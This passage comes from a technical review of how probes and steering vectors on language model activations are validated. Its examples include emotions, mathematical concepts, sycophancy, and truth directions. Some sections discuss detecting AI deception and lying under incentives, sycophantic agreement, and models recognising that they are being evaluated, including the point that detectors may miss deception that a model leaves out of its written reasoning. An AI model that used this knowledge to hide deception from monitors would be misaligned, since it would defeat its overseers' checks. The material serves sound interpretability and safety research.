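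When the data cannot be balanced, the nuisance can be erased from the activations instead. Klein computed the difference in mean activations between texts with and without the nuisance, once among texts with the target and once among texts without it, to keep the target out of the resulting directions. Klein then removed these directions from the activations before fitting a logistic regression. This reduced the shift from 0.22 to 0.07 for Qwen's biographies, with almost no loss of AUROC, and from 0.83 to 0.34 for its restaurant reviews.

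A researcher who already has many probes can also choose the one with the highest AUROC on texts where the target and the nuisance disagree. For Qwen's "service" score, this choice reduced the average shift from 0.69 to 0.54 and lowered AUROC by 0.012. When the candidates included erased probes, the shift fell to 0.34 and AUROC fell by 0.007. These texts are useful for comparing probes but not for validating one. Good service always comes with bad food in them, so a score that measured only bad food would rank them perfectly.

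The loss of AUROC was larger for toxicity probes, which Klein trained on online comments where toxicity usually went together with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate probes tended to score harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. Choosing probes by their performance on conflicting cases, with erased probes among the options, cut Qwen's sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.15 but lowered AUROC by 0.034. This trade-off seems worthwhile for a moderation system, and much of the lost AUROC had come from treating a mention of these groups as evidence of toxicity.

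### Control tasks

A probe can also be accurate because it has memorised its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label in the training and test texts, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the one assigned to each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

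| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could also memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

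Selectivity is hard to interpret on its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and it is safest to compare it between probes that use the same activations.

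Studies of abstract concepts often use a simpler control. Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the training labels, refitted their probes and tested them against the true labels. Accuracy fell to about 50%, but a probe that had memorised every shuffled label would score about the same. The drop therefore does not support their conclusion that the probes had not learned the concepts by themselves. Hewitt and Liang's control can detect memorisation because it tests the probe against the same random labels it was trained on.

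The other control is more convincing. It compressed each activation from 4,096 numbers to 40 before fitting the probe for ambition. A probe with 40 weights has little capacity to memorise thousands of texts, yet at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B it was still 78% accurate, compared with 91% for a probe fitted to all 4,096 numbers.

Shuffling labels is more informative when it preserves a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations would lead to success on a task. Some positions in the text had higher success rates than others, so a probe might have predicted success from position alone. Control probes were trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 comparisons, by an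 average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they detected more than position.

High selectivity shows that the activations contain some information about the labels, but that information may be about a nuisance property that correlates with the labels. For example, a probe trained to detect CEOs might detect pinstripes instead, and it would still pass a control task easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the model genuinely encodes the target property.

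### How much the words alone reveal

For text, the simplest alternative explanation of a direction's accuracy is that it tracks vocabulary. Researchers can test this by fitting a classifier to the words of the texts, without using a language model. The words are usually weighted by TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and the fewer other texts contain it. If this classifier is as accurate as the direction, the direction's accuracy is no evidence that it represents anything beyond vocabulary.

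Word statistics detect some concepts better than others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that they reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, both of which tend to involve telltale words. For sentiment, word statistics reached 0.83 and a method using activations reached 0.97, probably because the sentiment of phrases like "not bad" depends on how the words combine.

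*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tried to predict the grade of evidence behind medical claims from the activations of 22 models. Word statistics were more accurate than activations, and adding activations to word statistics did not improve accuracy for any model. The apparent representation of evidence strength therefore extends no further than the wording of the claims.

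Even carefully matched texts can differ in their wording. Scherbakov and colleagues found that word statistics still separated the two sides of the matched pairs in Feature Stories with a median AUROC of 0.986. When they masked the most distinguishing words in ten pairs, the direction stayed largely the same for most of them. A strong word-statistics baseline means that accuracy on those texts can't show whether a direction measures the concept, but it doesn't prove that the direction consists of a few telltale words. To tell which is true, researchers need texts in which the concept appears without those words, or vice versa.

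### Emotions without emotion words

Earlier studies had mostly used sentences like "I was devastated", so an emotion probe might only have detected the word "devastated". For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a woman sits at a table set for two. There is an untouched plate, and opposite her are a man's photograph and an urn. The scenes cover eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation, and are compared with 96 unemotional scenes.

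Linear probes on six models from the Llama and Gemma families distinguished emotional from unemotional scenes almost perfectly, with AUROCs that round to 1.000. The unemotional scenes were plainer, so the probes might have been detecting vivid writing. To check this, Keeman scored 24 more scenes that had as much sensory detail as the emotional ones but no emotion. The probe classified none of them as emotional and gave them an average probability of 4% of being so.

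The eight emotions were slightly harder to tell apart in the new scenes, which contain no emotion words. The AUROC was at least 0.999 on ordinary emotional sentences, but on the new scenes it was 0.93 to 0.95 for the two smallest models (about a billion parameters each) and 0.98 to 0.99 for the larger ones. Probes also transferred better from the new scenes to ordinary sentences (0.92 to 0.96) than from ordinary sentences to the new scenes (0.81 to 0.94). It may therefore help to train emotion probes on texts without emotion words.

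These results are good evidence that the probes don't only detect emotion words, but they don't rule out every explanation based on vocabulary. The word "urn" can reveal a scene's emotion as clearly as "devastated" does. Keeman checked the scenes against fixed lists of emotion words, but a word-statistics classifier fitted to the scenes themselves would have been a harder test. The binary probes also reached peak performance by layer 6 at the latest, as we might expect if fairly simple features of the wording were enough.

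The scenes may also confound emotion with topic, because those for grief always involve bereavement, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Keeman tested whether scenes with the same emotion but different topics were more similar than scenes with different emotions. None of the 48 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. He estimates that they had only a 20–40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed, so the results provide little evidence either way. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) has since released a set of texts of this kind for other researchers to use.

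### Mathematics as an answer key

Mathematical concepts have exact definitions, so researchers can't dispute whether every square is a rectangle the way they can dispute what counts as grief. Gangloff (2026) used such definitions to test concept directions in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*.

He collected 201 mathematical concepts: 101 structures (such as squares, trees and groups), 35 techniques, 24 constructions, 18 individual objects, 14 properties and 9 theorems. The structures form a graph in which an arrow runs from one to another if every example of the first is an example of the second. For example, an arrow runs from square to rectangle, and another from rectangle to parallelogram. The number of steps between two structures, ignoring the direction of the arrows, measures how closely related they are.

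Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. It was instructed not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. Gangloff ran the texts through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He computed the concept vectors with much the same method used for Claude's emotion vectors, but he used only the last token of each text and did not remove components of neutral text.

#### Closeness without inclusion

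The vectors separated texts about their concept from other texts with an average AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, while word statistics reached 0.98. The comparison slightly favors word statistics, because they used the whole text and the vectors used only the activation at its last token. Even so, the vectors' scores are not evidence that they represent more than mathematical vocabulary.

To test for inclusion, Gangloff needed a measure that can differ between the two orders of a pair, which the cosine cannot. He took the average score of one concept's texts along another concept's vector and divided it by the average score of the other concept's own texts. With scores measured from the average text, this ratio is roughly

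r(a → b) = (v_a · v_b) / |v_b|²

Suppose the vector for rectangles is (1, 0) and the vector for squares is (1, 1), where the second entry represents equal sides. Texts about squares would score as high for "rectangle" as texts about rectangles do, because r = 1 / 1 = 1. Texts about rectangles would score only half as high for "square" as texts about squares do, because r = 1 / 2. The difference would show which concept includes the other.

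The real vectors did not behave like this. In 520 pairs of structures in which one includes the other, the ratio was larger in the expected order only 54–59% of the time, and the confidence intervals included 50%. By the formula above, this comparison depends only on which vector is longer when their dot product is positive, so a pair of mean differences can encode little about inclusion. In a separate test that did not depend on length alone, texts about a structure should score higher for the structures that include it than for unrelated structures the same number of steps away. They did in 49–55% of comparisons, which is also consistent with chance.

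The vectors reflected closeness. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ratio for a structure and another that includes it fell from 0.42 when they were three steps apart to 0.26 when they were five steps apart. But the word statistics showed the same pattern, and the ratios no longer fell with distance after Gangloff removed the part those statistics could explain.

Vector arithmetic, as in "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen", did not work well either. A monoid, for instance, is a semigroup with an identity element, so its vector might be a combination of the vectors for "semigroup" and "identity element". For 14 structures, the best combination of this kind accounted for only about 20% of the structure's vector, while combinations of random concepts accounted for 12–17%.

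#### The models represent more than the vectors do

To check whether the failure to capture inclusion arose because the models do not represent it, Gangloff trained a linear probe on statements such as "x is a c" and "x is not a c", where x is an object and c a structure. He then tested the probe on structures missing from its training data. The difficult cases were near misses, in which the object belongs to a broader class but not to the one in the statement. The probe distinguished true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The same kind of probe trained on word counts did worse than guessing.

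The concept vectors were little better than chance at identifying which objects belong to a structure, with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.67. Gangloff also computed another mean difference by asking the models questions of the form "Is x a c?" and taking the activations at the object's name. He subtracted the average for objects that are not examples of the structure from the average for objects that are. This direction did much better, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.89 on new questions and 0.73 to 0.89 on ordinary texts about the objects.

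So the main problem was the original contrast set, not the arithmetic of mean differences. The set compared texts about rectangles with texts about everything else, which defines the topic of rectangles rather than the property of being one. The question-based direction does not completely solve this problem. On texts about two objects, only one of which belongs to the structure, it ranked that object higher in at most two of six cases.

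#### A narrow range for steering

Steering did little to validate these vectors. Gangloff measured steering strength as a fraction of typical activation length. In the 32-billion-parameter model, adding a broader concept's vector to a text about a narrower concept had the intended effect on the vector's own score only at strengths from 0.15 to 0.55. In the smaller model, the effective range began at 0.36. Weaker additions had too little effect, and stronger ones made the text incoherent.

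Even within this range, the text barely changed. On everyday questions such as how many seconds there are in a week, steering at 0.55 raised the vector's score for the concept more than inserting a relevant sentence did, but a language model judge detected only the inserted sentence. The vector's score is therefore a poor measure of whether steering has worked. Steering did work a little where the concept was already relevant. In the smaller model, it raised the frequency of a broader concept's name in texts about a narrower one from 0.51 to as much as 0.73 occurrences per 100 words.

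Gangloff has a partial explanation. For each concept, he estimated the direction that most increases the probability of its name. The cosines between this direction and the concept vector were mostly near zero for mathematics (a median of 0.01 to 0.02) and averaged 0.06 to 0.09 for emotions. All of these are small, but the difference means that a mathematical vector has to be several times longer to have the same effect on the name's probability. Mathematical text may also leave less room for steering, since a text can be made slightly sadder, whereas a concept like "rectangular" doesn't come in degrees.

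Several of the study's negative results rest on small samples, including the 14 combinations and the six pairs of objects, and one small model wrote most of the texts. Repeating the main tests with texts from Wikipedia did not change the results for inclusion. Mathematics is unlike most subjects that concern safety researchers, but it is one of the few areas where a missing part of a concept is easy to see. Nobody can tell from the emotion studies whether their vectors omit something similar.

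### Different vectors that steer alike

Successful steering is often the main evidence that a direction represents a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it cannot single out one direction. For small changes, the effect of adding αv to an activation is approximately

new output = old output + α × J v

where J is a matrix that describes how each output responds to each entry of the activation. If some vector u has no effect on the output, so that J u = 0, then v and v + u have the same effect. For example, if later layers ignored the third entry of an activation, steering with (1, 2, 0) and with (1, 2, 5) would give identical outputs, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.41. Behaviour alone could never show which of them was the "real" direction.

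The algebra is correct, but it applies only if J maps some directions to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether this matters in practice with five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the generated texts for the trait. On average, the scores differed from those for the original vectors by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. They also compared steering vectors computed from mean differences with those computed from principal components. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

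This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The perturbed vector still contains all of the original, so it is not surprising that it affects the trait similarly. Two vectors can also get similar scores because neither has much effect. This would naturally explain the most striking case, in which two sentiment vectors gave similar results despite pointing in largely opposite directions. In a test on different kinds of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

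Their own measurements also show that the perpendicular vectors affected the output. Adding one changed the model's next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had, so the later layers did not discard it. The classifiers apparently missed these changes because they measured only one trait.

They also did not establish that most directions have no effect. They estimated the number of unused dimensions from the variation among activations on 200 prompts. With 200 prompts, activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have seemed unused however the model used them. The method also doesn't measure which changes in activations affect later layers.

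Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction for the concept, because many vectors can change one trait by a similar amount. These vectors may still have very different side effects, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable.

### What each test can rule out

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC on new texts | The direction is noise | A nuisance that usually accompanies the concept |
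| Control task | The probe memorised its examples | Real information about the wrong property |
| Better accuracy than word statistics | Vocabulary explains all of the score | Tone, topic or plot |
| Texts without the obvious words | The score needs those words | Less obvious words, such as "urn" |
| Edits to one nuisance | The score depends on that nuisance | Every other nuisance |
| Known relations between concepts | The direction misses those relations | Aspects of the concept that they don't cover |
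| Steering | The direction has no influence on the output | Other directions that work as well, and side effects |

Failing a test does not always count against a direction. Gangloff's vectors had little effect when used for steering, but they still reflected which concepts are related. If a direction does no better than word statistics, the texts may just have been too easy.

For a probe meant to detect lying, word statistics and edits are probably the best tests to start with. A researcher could write blunt and tactful versions of the same lie and the same truth, then check that the score depends on whether the statement is a lie rather than on how blunt it is. This takes an afternoon and tests for a confusion that would matter in use, but the researcher has to think of bluntness first.

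The most worrying nuisances are those nobody has identified. No test in the table detects them directly, but examining the highest-scoring examples sometimes reveals them, as it did with the pinstripes and with the probe for hidden emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues abandoned.

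## When one word covers several directions

Studies that define a concept differently can find nearly perpendicular directions for it. Studies of sycophancy, deception and truth have reported similar results. The word may cover several behaviours, or the model may represent a single behaviour differently in different contexts.

### Agreeing with the user and flattering the user

Sycophancy usually means excessive agreement with the user, or flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates these. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5. If the model answers 5 too, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6 and the model agreed, that would be genuine agreement. If the model calls the user brilliant, that is sycophantic praise, whichever number it gives. The team used sums and simple facts that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally,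 so a wrong answer was unlikely to reflect ignorance.

They computed mean differences for the three behaviours at every layer of Qwen3-30B, using nine datasets, and compared the main direction for each behaviour.

| Directions compared | Cosine, layers 2–10 | Cosine, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic and genuine agreement | about 0.99 | about 0.07 |
| Praise and either kind of agreement | below 0.2 | below 0.2 |

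Four other models showed the same pattern. It is tempting to conclude that the later layers have one mechanism for honest agreement and another for sycophantic agreement, but the cosine of 0.07 doesn't show this. Suppose that activations have two entries, one for whether the reply agrees with the user and one for whether it is correct. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, 0), genuine agreement (1, 1), correct disagreement (0, 1) and incorrect disagreement (0, 0). If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three replies gives

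sycophantic agreement: (1, 0) − (1/3, 2/3) = (2/3, −2/3)

genuine agreement: (1, 1) − (1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 2/3)

These directions are perpendicular, although both use the same "agreement" entry. In an early layer that does not yet represent whether the reply is correct, the second entry would be missing and the cosine between them would be 1.

The steering results also don't show on their own that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate directions. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims and barely changed genuine agreement. Subtracting the direction for genuine agreement made it reject correct claims and barely changed sycophantic agreement. But a single direction for agreeing with people would have produced the same results, because the unsteered model already accepted every correct claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement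 could not rise and sycophantic agreement could hardly fall. The effects persisted after Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the other behaviours' directions from each vector, which is better evidence that the two are separate. The evidence that praise is separate is stronger, because its direction had a low cosine with agreement at every layer and steering towards it left both kinds of agreement nearly unchanged.

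In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would agree with users on both sides of an issue. In one conversation the user says that cats are better than dogs and asks whether the model agrees, and in another the user says the reverse. A model that says yes both times is deferring to the user. On seven of 25 topics, the model usually agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average. Buchan then computed a direction by subtracting the average activation before the model agreed from the average before it disagreed.

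Steering with this direction cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%. It also cut agreement with correct facts, such as the Earth being round, by 20%. (Buchan gives 14% elsewhere, for correct statements that started at 95.7% agreement on average. That group can't include all six correct statements, because one started at only 55%.) Testing only false claims would not have revealed this side effect, because the model hardly ever agreed with them before steering.

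The two studies are compatible because they used different data. Buchan recorded only whether the model agreed, and some of the statements it agreed with were true. In the two-entry example, subtracting the average disagreement from the average agreement gives (1, 1/2) − (0, 1/2) = (1, 0), which is agreement in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues also recorded whether each claim was correct, and they counted genuine agreement as a negative example of sycophantic agreement. All their questions had right answers, whereas most of Buchan's sycophantic topics were matters of taste. Buchan steered at layer 8, where the two kinds of agreement may not have separated yet, but the side effect also appeared at layer 16.

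Buchan found that activations before sycophantic agreement and before factual agreement occupied clearly different subspaces, even though the steering direction projected equally onto both. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, because one group of conversations was about topics like pets and coffee and the other was about science.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy in yet another way, as abandoning a correct answer when the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Steering a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced the rate of such reversals from 41% to 34% in Gemma-3-4B and from 52% to 25% in Llama-3.2-3B. A developer who reports reducing sycophancy could mean any of these behaviours, and reducing one may not reduce the others.

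### Lying on instruction and lying unprompted

Researchers can easily collect lies by telling a model to lie, but a monitor needs to catch lies that a model tells without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user asked about that fact. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit information. Others gave it only an incentive to deceive.

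Over the tokens of the reply, at layer 35, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Chance would give about 0.011. Probes transferred well, though better in one direction than the other:

| Probe trained on | AUROC, instructed deception | AUROC, spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.918 |
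| Spontaneous deception | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to identify the kind of deception. Trained on instructed examples, it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

For steering, directions from instructed deception generally worked better. On a scale from 0 to 100, replies to the prompts without instructions had an average fabrication score of 6. Adding the instructed direction raised it to 85, and adding the spontaneous one raised it to 46. Luikham suggests that instructed deception is more explicit in the activations. A simpler explanation may be that the vector represents the instruction, since the best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, and an instructed prompt tells the model to lie or to be honest. Adding the vector would then be much like telling the model to lie. At that token, the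 instructed and spontaneous directions were close to perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.01.

Luikham also labeled the two kinds of examples differently, using the instruction in the prompt as the label for the instructed examples and GPT-4.1 Mini's judgments of the replies for the spontaneous ones. Luikham's own ratings agreed with the model's on 85% of a sample for fabrication and 82% for omission. Such a judge can detect that a reply contradicts the stated fact or leaves it out, but a false reply is not necessarily deceptive.

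*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Applying this label requires a claim about what the model believes and is trying to do, but the text of a reply is often consistent with several such claims.

A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be carrying out a learned response without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model may also say something false because it is playing a part. One prompt in a published honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. A prompt may also change what the model believes.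 When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think this is better described as a changed belief than as a lie.

Researchers can test for strategic lying by varying what the listener already knows, since a strategic liar should respond to that. But inferring a belief from behaviour usually requires knowing the goal. We can be fairly sure that a hungry dog wants food, but we know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt.

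Researchers who tried to detect only statements that the model believes to be false would not need to establish intent, but they would still need to establish what the model believes. Labels based on the model's written reasoning are convincing when it writes out a plan to deceive, but a response would be labelled honest whenever the plan was left unwritten. *Did you lie?* (2026) accepts that nobody can directly verify claims about a model's beliefs, and proposes supporting them with a structured argument that combines measurements, such as how often a detector misses lies, with explicit assumptions about how those measurements carry over to real use.

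Luikham's cosine of about 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret. The part the two directions share could represent deceiving someone, contradicting a fact in the prompt, or playing a dishonest character, because both sets of scenarios could prompt the model to do all three.

### Truth about cities, sums and lies

Simple true and false statements avoid most of these problems with labels, but researchers have disagreed since about 2023 over whether models have a general truth direction. According to Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Marks and Tegmark found directions that worked across topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann found that another team's classifiers failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger and colleagues then proposed that models represent truth in a plane. One direction in that plane, g, separates true from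 false in both plain and negated sentences, while another, p, works for plain sentences but reverses for negated ones.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified plain sentences almost perfectly but got nearly all negated ones wrong, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, they worked on both. The early probes may have detected whether the city and the country belong together, a match that makes a plain sentence true and a negated one false.

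A little algebra shows how much the layer matters. Plain sentences give the truth direction g + p, and negated sentences give g − p. If g and p are perpendicular,

cosine = (|g|² − |p|²) / (|g|² + |p|²)

At layer 7, g explained about 10% of the variation related to truth and p about 38%. If we use these shares in place of the squared lengths of g and p, the cosine between the truth directions for plain and negated sentences is about −0.58. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the shares were about equal, so the cosine is about 0. In later layers, g's share is much larger than p's and the cosine approaches 1. Three teams that each studied a different layer could therefore correctly report that the two directions were opposed, unrelated or nearly the same at their layer. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing.

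Truth directions still differed between tasks in later layers. A probe trained on statements about whether two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements that require counting among five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82 on them, so the information was present along a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple facts also changed their truth directions, making them almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to simple facts without instructions of this kind, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with them.

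*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they did little better than guessing (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer for that of a user who claimed expertise. The probes did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that test, the team counted true statements as lies because such statements violated the user's expectation, which is a debatable definition of a lie.

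A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones. This evidence is limited because such a probe can combine unrelated directions. For example, if one kind of truth lies along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), the direction (1, 1) detects both. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why the general direction failed at steering. On factual questions, steering a smaller Llama model along most of the specific directions slightly raised the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction slightly lowered it. A stricter test of generality would apply the probe to a kind of truth absent from its training data.

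*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from three smaller models. It found that probes generally failed to transfer between tasks, and it described most pairs of directions as nearly orthogonal because their cosines were below 0.5. That is a loose threshold, since a cosine of 0.4 would still be far above chance. The paper also studied whether the model's own answers were correct, which is a different kind of truth.

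Ordinary cosines can be misleading here for another reason. Two probes may differ mainly in dimensions where activations hardly vary, and then they give almost the same scores despite a low cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the activations on the test texts:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those texts. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a near-perfect probe will rank the texts in nearly the same order. So two truth probes with a low ordinary cosine may still agree about almost every statement.

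### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

A direction can also change when only the wording of the prompt does. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The usual contrast set places tasks in prompts that announce a test and in prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, paired them in all 36 possible ways around identical tasks, and computed a mean difference for every pair in ten models.

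Directions from the same wording but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, 40% came from the wording of the test announcement, and 32% came from the wording of the ordinary prompt. The 0.37 average includes pairs that used the same test announcement or the same ordinary prompt. Based on these percentages, pairs with neither in common would have a cosine of about 0.27.

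The wording also affected whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size, a question on which two earlier studies had disagreed. On four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël obtained correlations with size ranging from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording, and 21 of the 36 were positive. Both published correlations fall within this range. Adding more tasks would hardly help, because different wordings rank the models differently. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking needs about nine wordings, even if the true differences between models are as large as published scores suggest. Four models are too few to estimate such numbers precisely, but the sign of the trend also depended on the wording in two other model families.

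### Telling the explanations apart

When one word yields several directions, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Poor data | The directions converge after researchers add examples and remove shortcuts |
| Several concepts | Each can be present without the others, and steering one leaves the others alone |
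| One concept plus context | A shared part of the direction works in contexts absent from training |
| One concept with several dimensions | The directions lie in one small subspace, where the examples form a regular shape |

Cosines alone are not enough to distinguish between them. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a vector that worked on questions from another dataset although it was not aligned with that dataset's own vector. The two vectors came from different layers, which may explain the low cosine. In another model, vectors had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, but steering with them had no effect.

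Poor data could explain the disagreement between wordings, and it is the easiest explanation to check. Noël found a cosine of 0.9995 between directions computed from different sets of tasks, which rules out sampling error but not the possibility that the probes rely on superficial features of the text. Word counts alone separated the texts usually used to score these probes with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions computed after randomly scrambling the labels reached 70–116% of one study's published scores. The disagreement therefore does not show that models have several kinds of evaluation awareness, or any kind at all.

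Some models represent the days of the week as a circle, so the concept has more than one dimension. The directions from one day to another all lie in the same plane, but someone who computed only a few of them might conclude that the model has several unrelated concepts of time. For example, if the days are evenly spaced, the direction from Monday to Thursday has a cosine of 0.62 with the direction from Tuesday to Friday and −0.22 with the direction from Wednesday to Saturday. To test whether the days lie in a plane, a researcher can average the activations for each day and check whether two principal components capture nearly all the variation between the averages.

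Two separate concepts span a plane, as a circle does, but they fill it differently. Agreement and correctness can occur in all four combinations, whereas fixing one coordinate on a circle leaves at most two possible values for the other. Sycophantic and genuine agreement therefore look more like combinations of two separate properties than like two points on a curve.

It is harder to tell several concepts from one concept plus context. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, propose a method called CARE that splits each direction into two parts:

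direction in context z = shared part + part specific to z

The part specific to each context has to be perpendicular to the shared part. For example, if a concept has the direction (3, 1) in formal text and (3, −1) in casual text, the shared part is (3, 0) and the specific parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). CARE fits all the parts at the same time to predict the concept's labels. It can also penalise a shared part that predicts better in some contexts than in others.

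In one experiment, the concept was whether a request was harmful, and the context was whether it was plain or disguised, for example as role-play. In the training data, 95% of harmful requests were disguised and 95% of harmless ones were plain, so a probe could learn to detect disguises instead of harm. The test data reversed this pattern. For Gemma-2B, the accuracy of the mean difference fell from 94.7% on data like the training set to 44.0% on the reversed data, while that of the shared part fell only from 91.0% to 81.5%. Adding the specific part to the shared part reduced accuracy there to 43.4%, so the specific part had apparently captured the disguise. The method does not always prevent this drop. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy of the shared part fell to 44.5% at one layer and 51.5% at another.

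Karlekar and colleagues check whether the specific parts contain information about the concept by swapping them, so that each text gets the part meant for the other context. If accuracy falls sharply, the concept's direction differs between contexts, and if accuracy doesn't change, it came from the shared part. The test gave the right answers for artificial concepts that the team had built into GPT-2's activations. Its results for honesty would be harder to check, because nobody knows the right answer.

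CARE requires someone to name the contexts in advance. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measure how far a direction rotates between questions without sorting them first. They use the persona-vector procedure with five pairs of prompts and 100 questions, and compute the difference in activations for each of the 500 combinations. Their measure, granularity, is

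G = average cosine between differences for the same question / average cosine over all pairs of differences

If both averages are 0.6, G is 1 and the direction is about as consistent across questions as within one. If the average is 0.6 within a question but 0.2 overall, G is 3, which means different prompts give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. A low average within a question suggests that the prompts are inconsistent, and researchers can rewrite them.

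Across 20 concepts in three models, concepts with higher granularity tended to show weaker steering at the best settings found (a correlation of −0.46) and to need a longer search for good settings (0.44). Both correlations are moderate. Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction often exists anyway and that much of the difficulty is in finding the right layer and strength.

Granularity shows that a direction rotates, but not why. The natural next step is to group the questions by their directions and read each group for what its questions have in common.

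## Comparing concepts across models by their relations to one another

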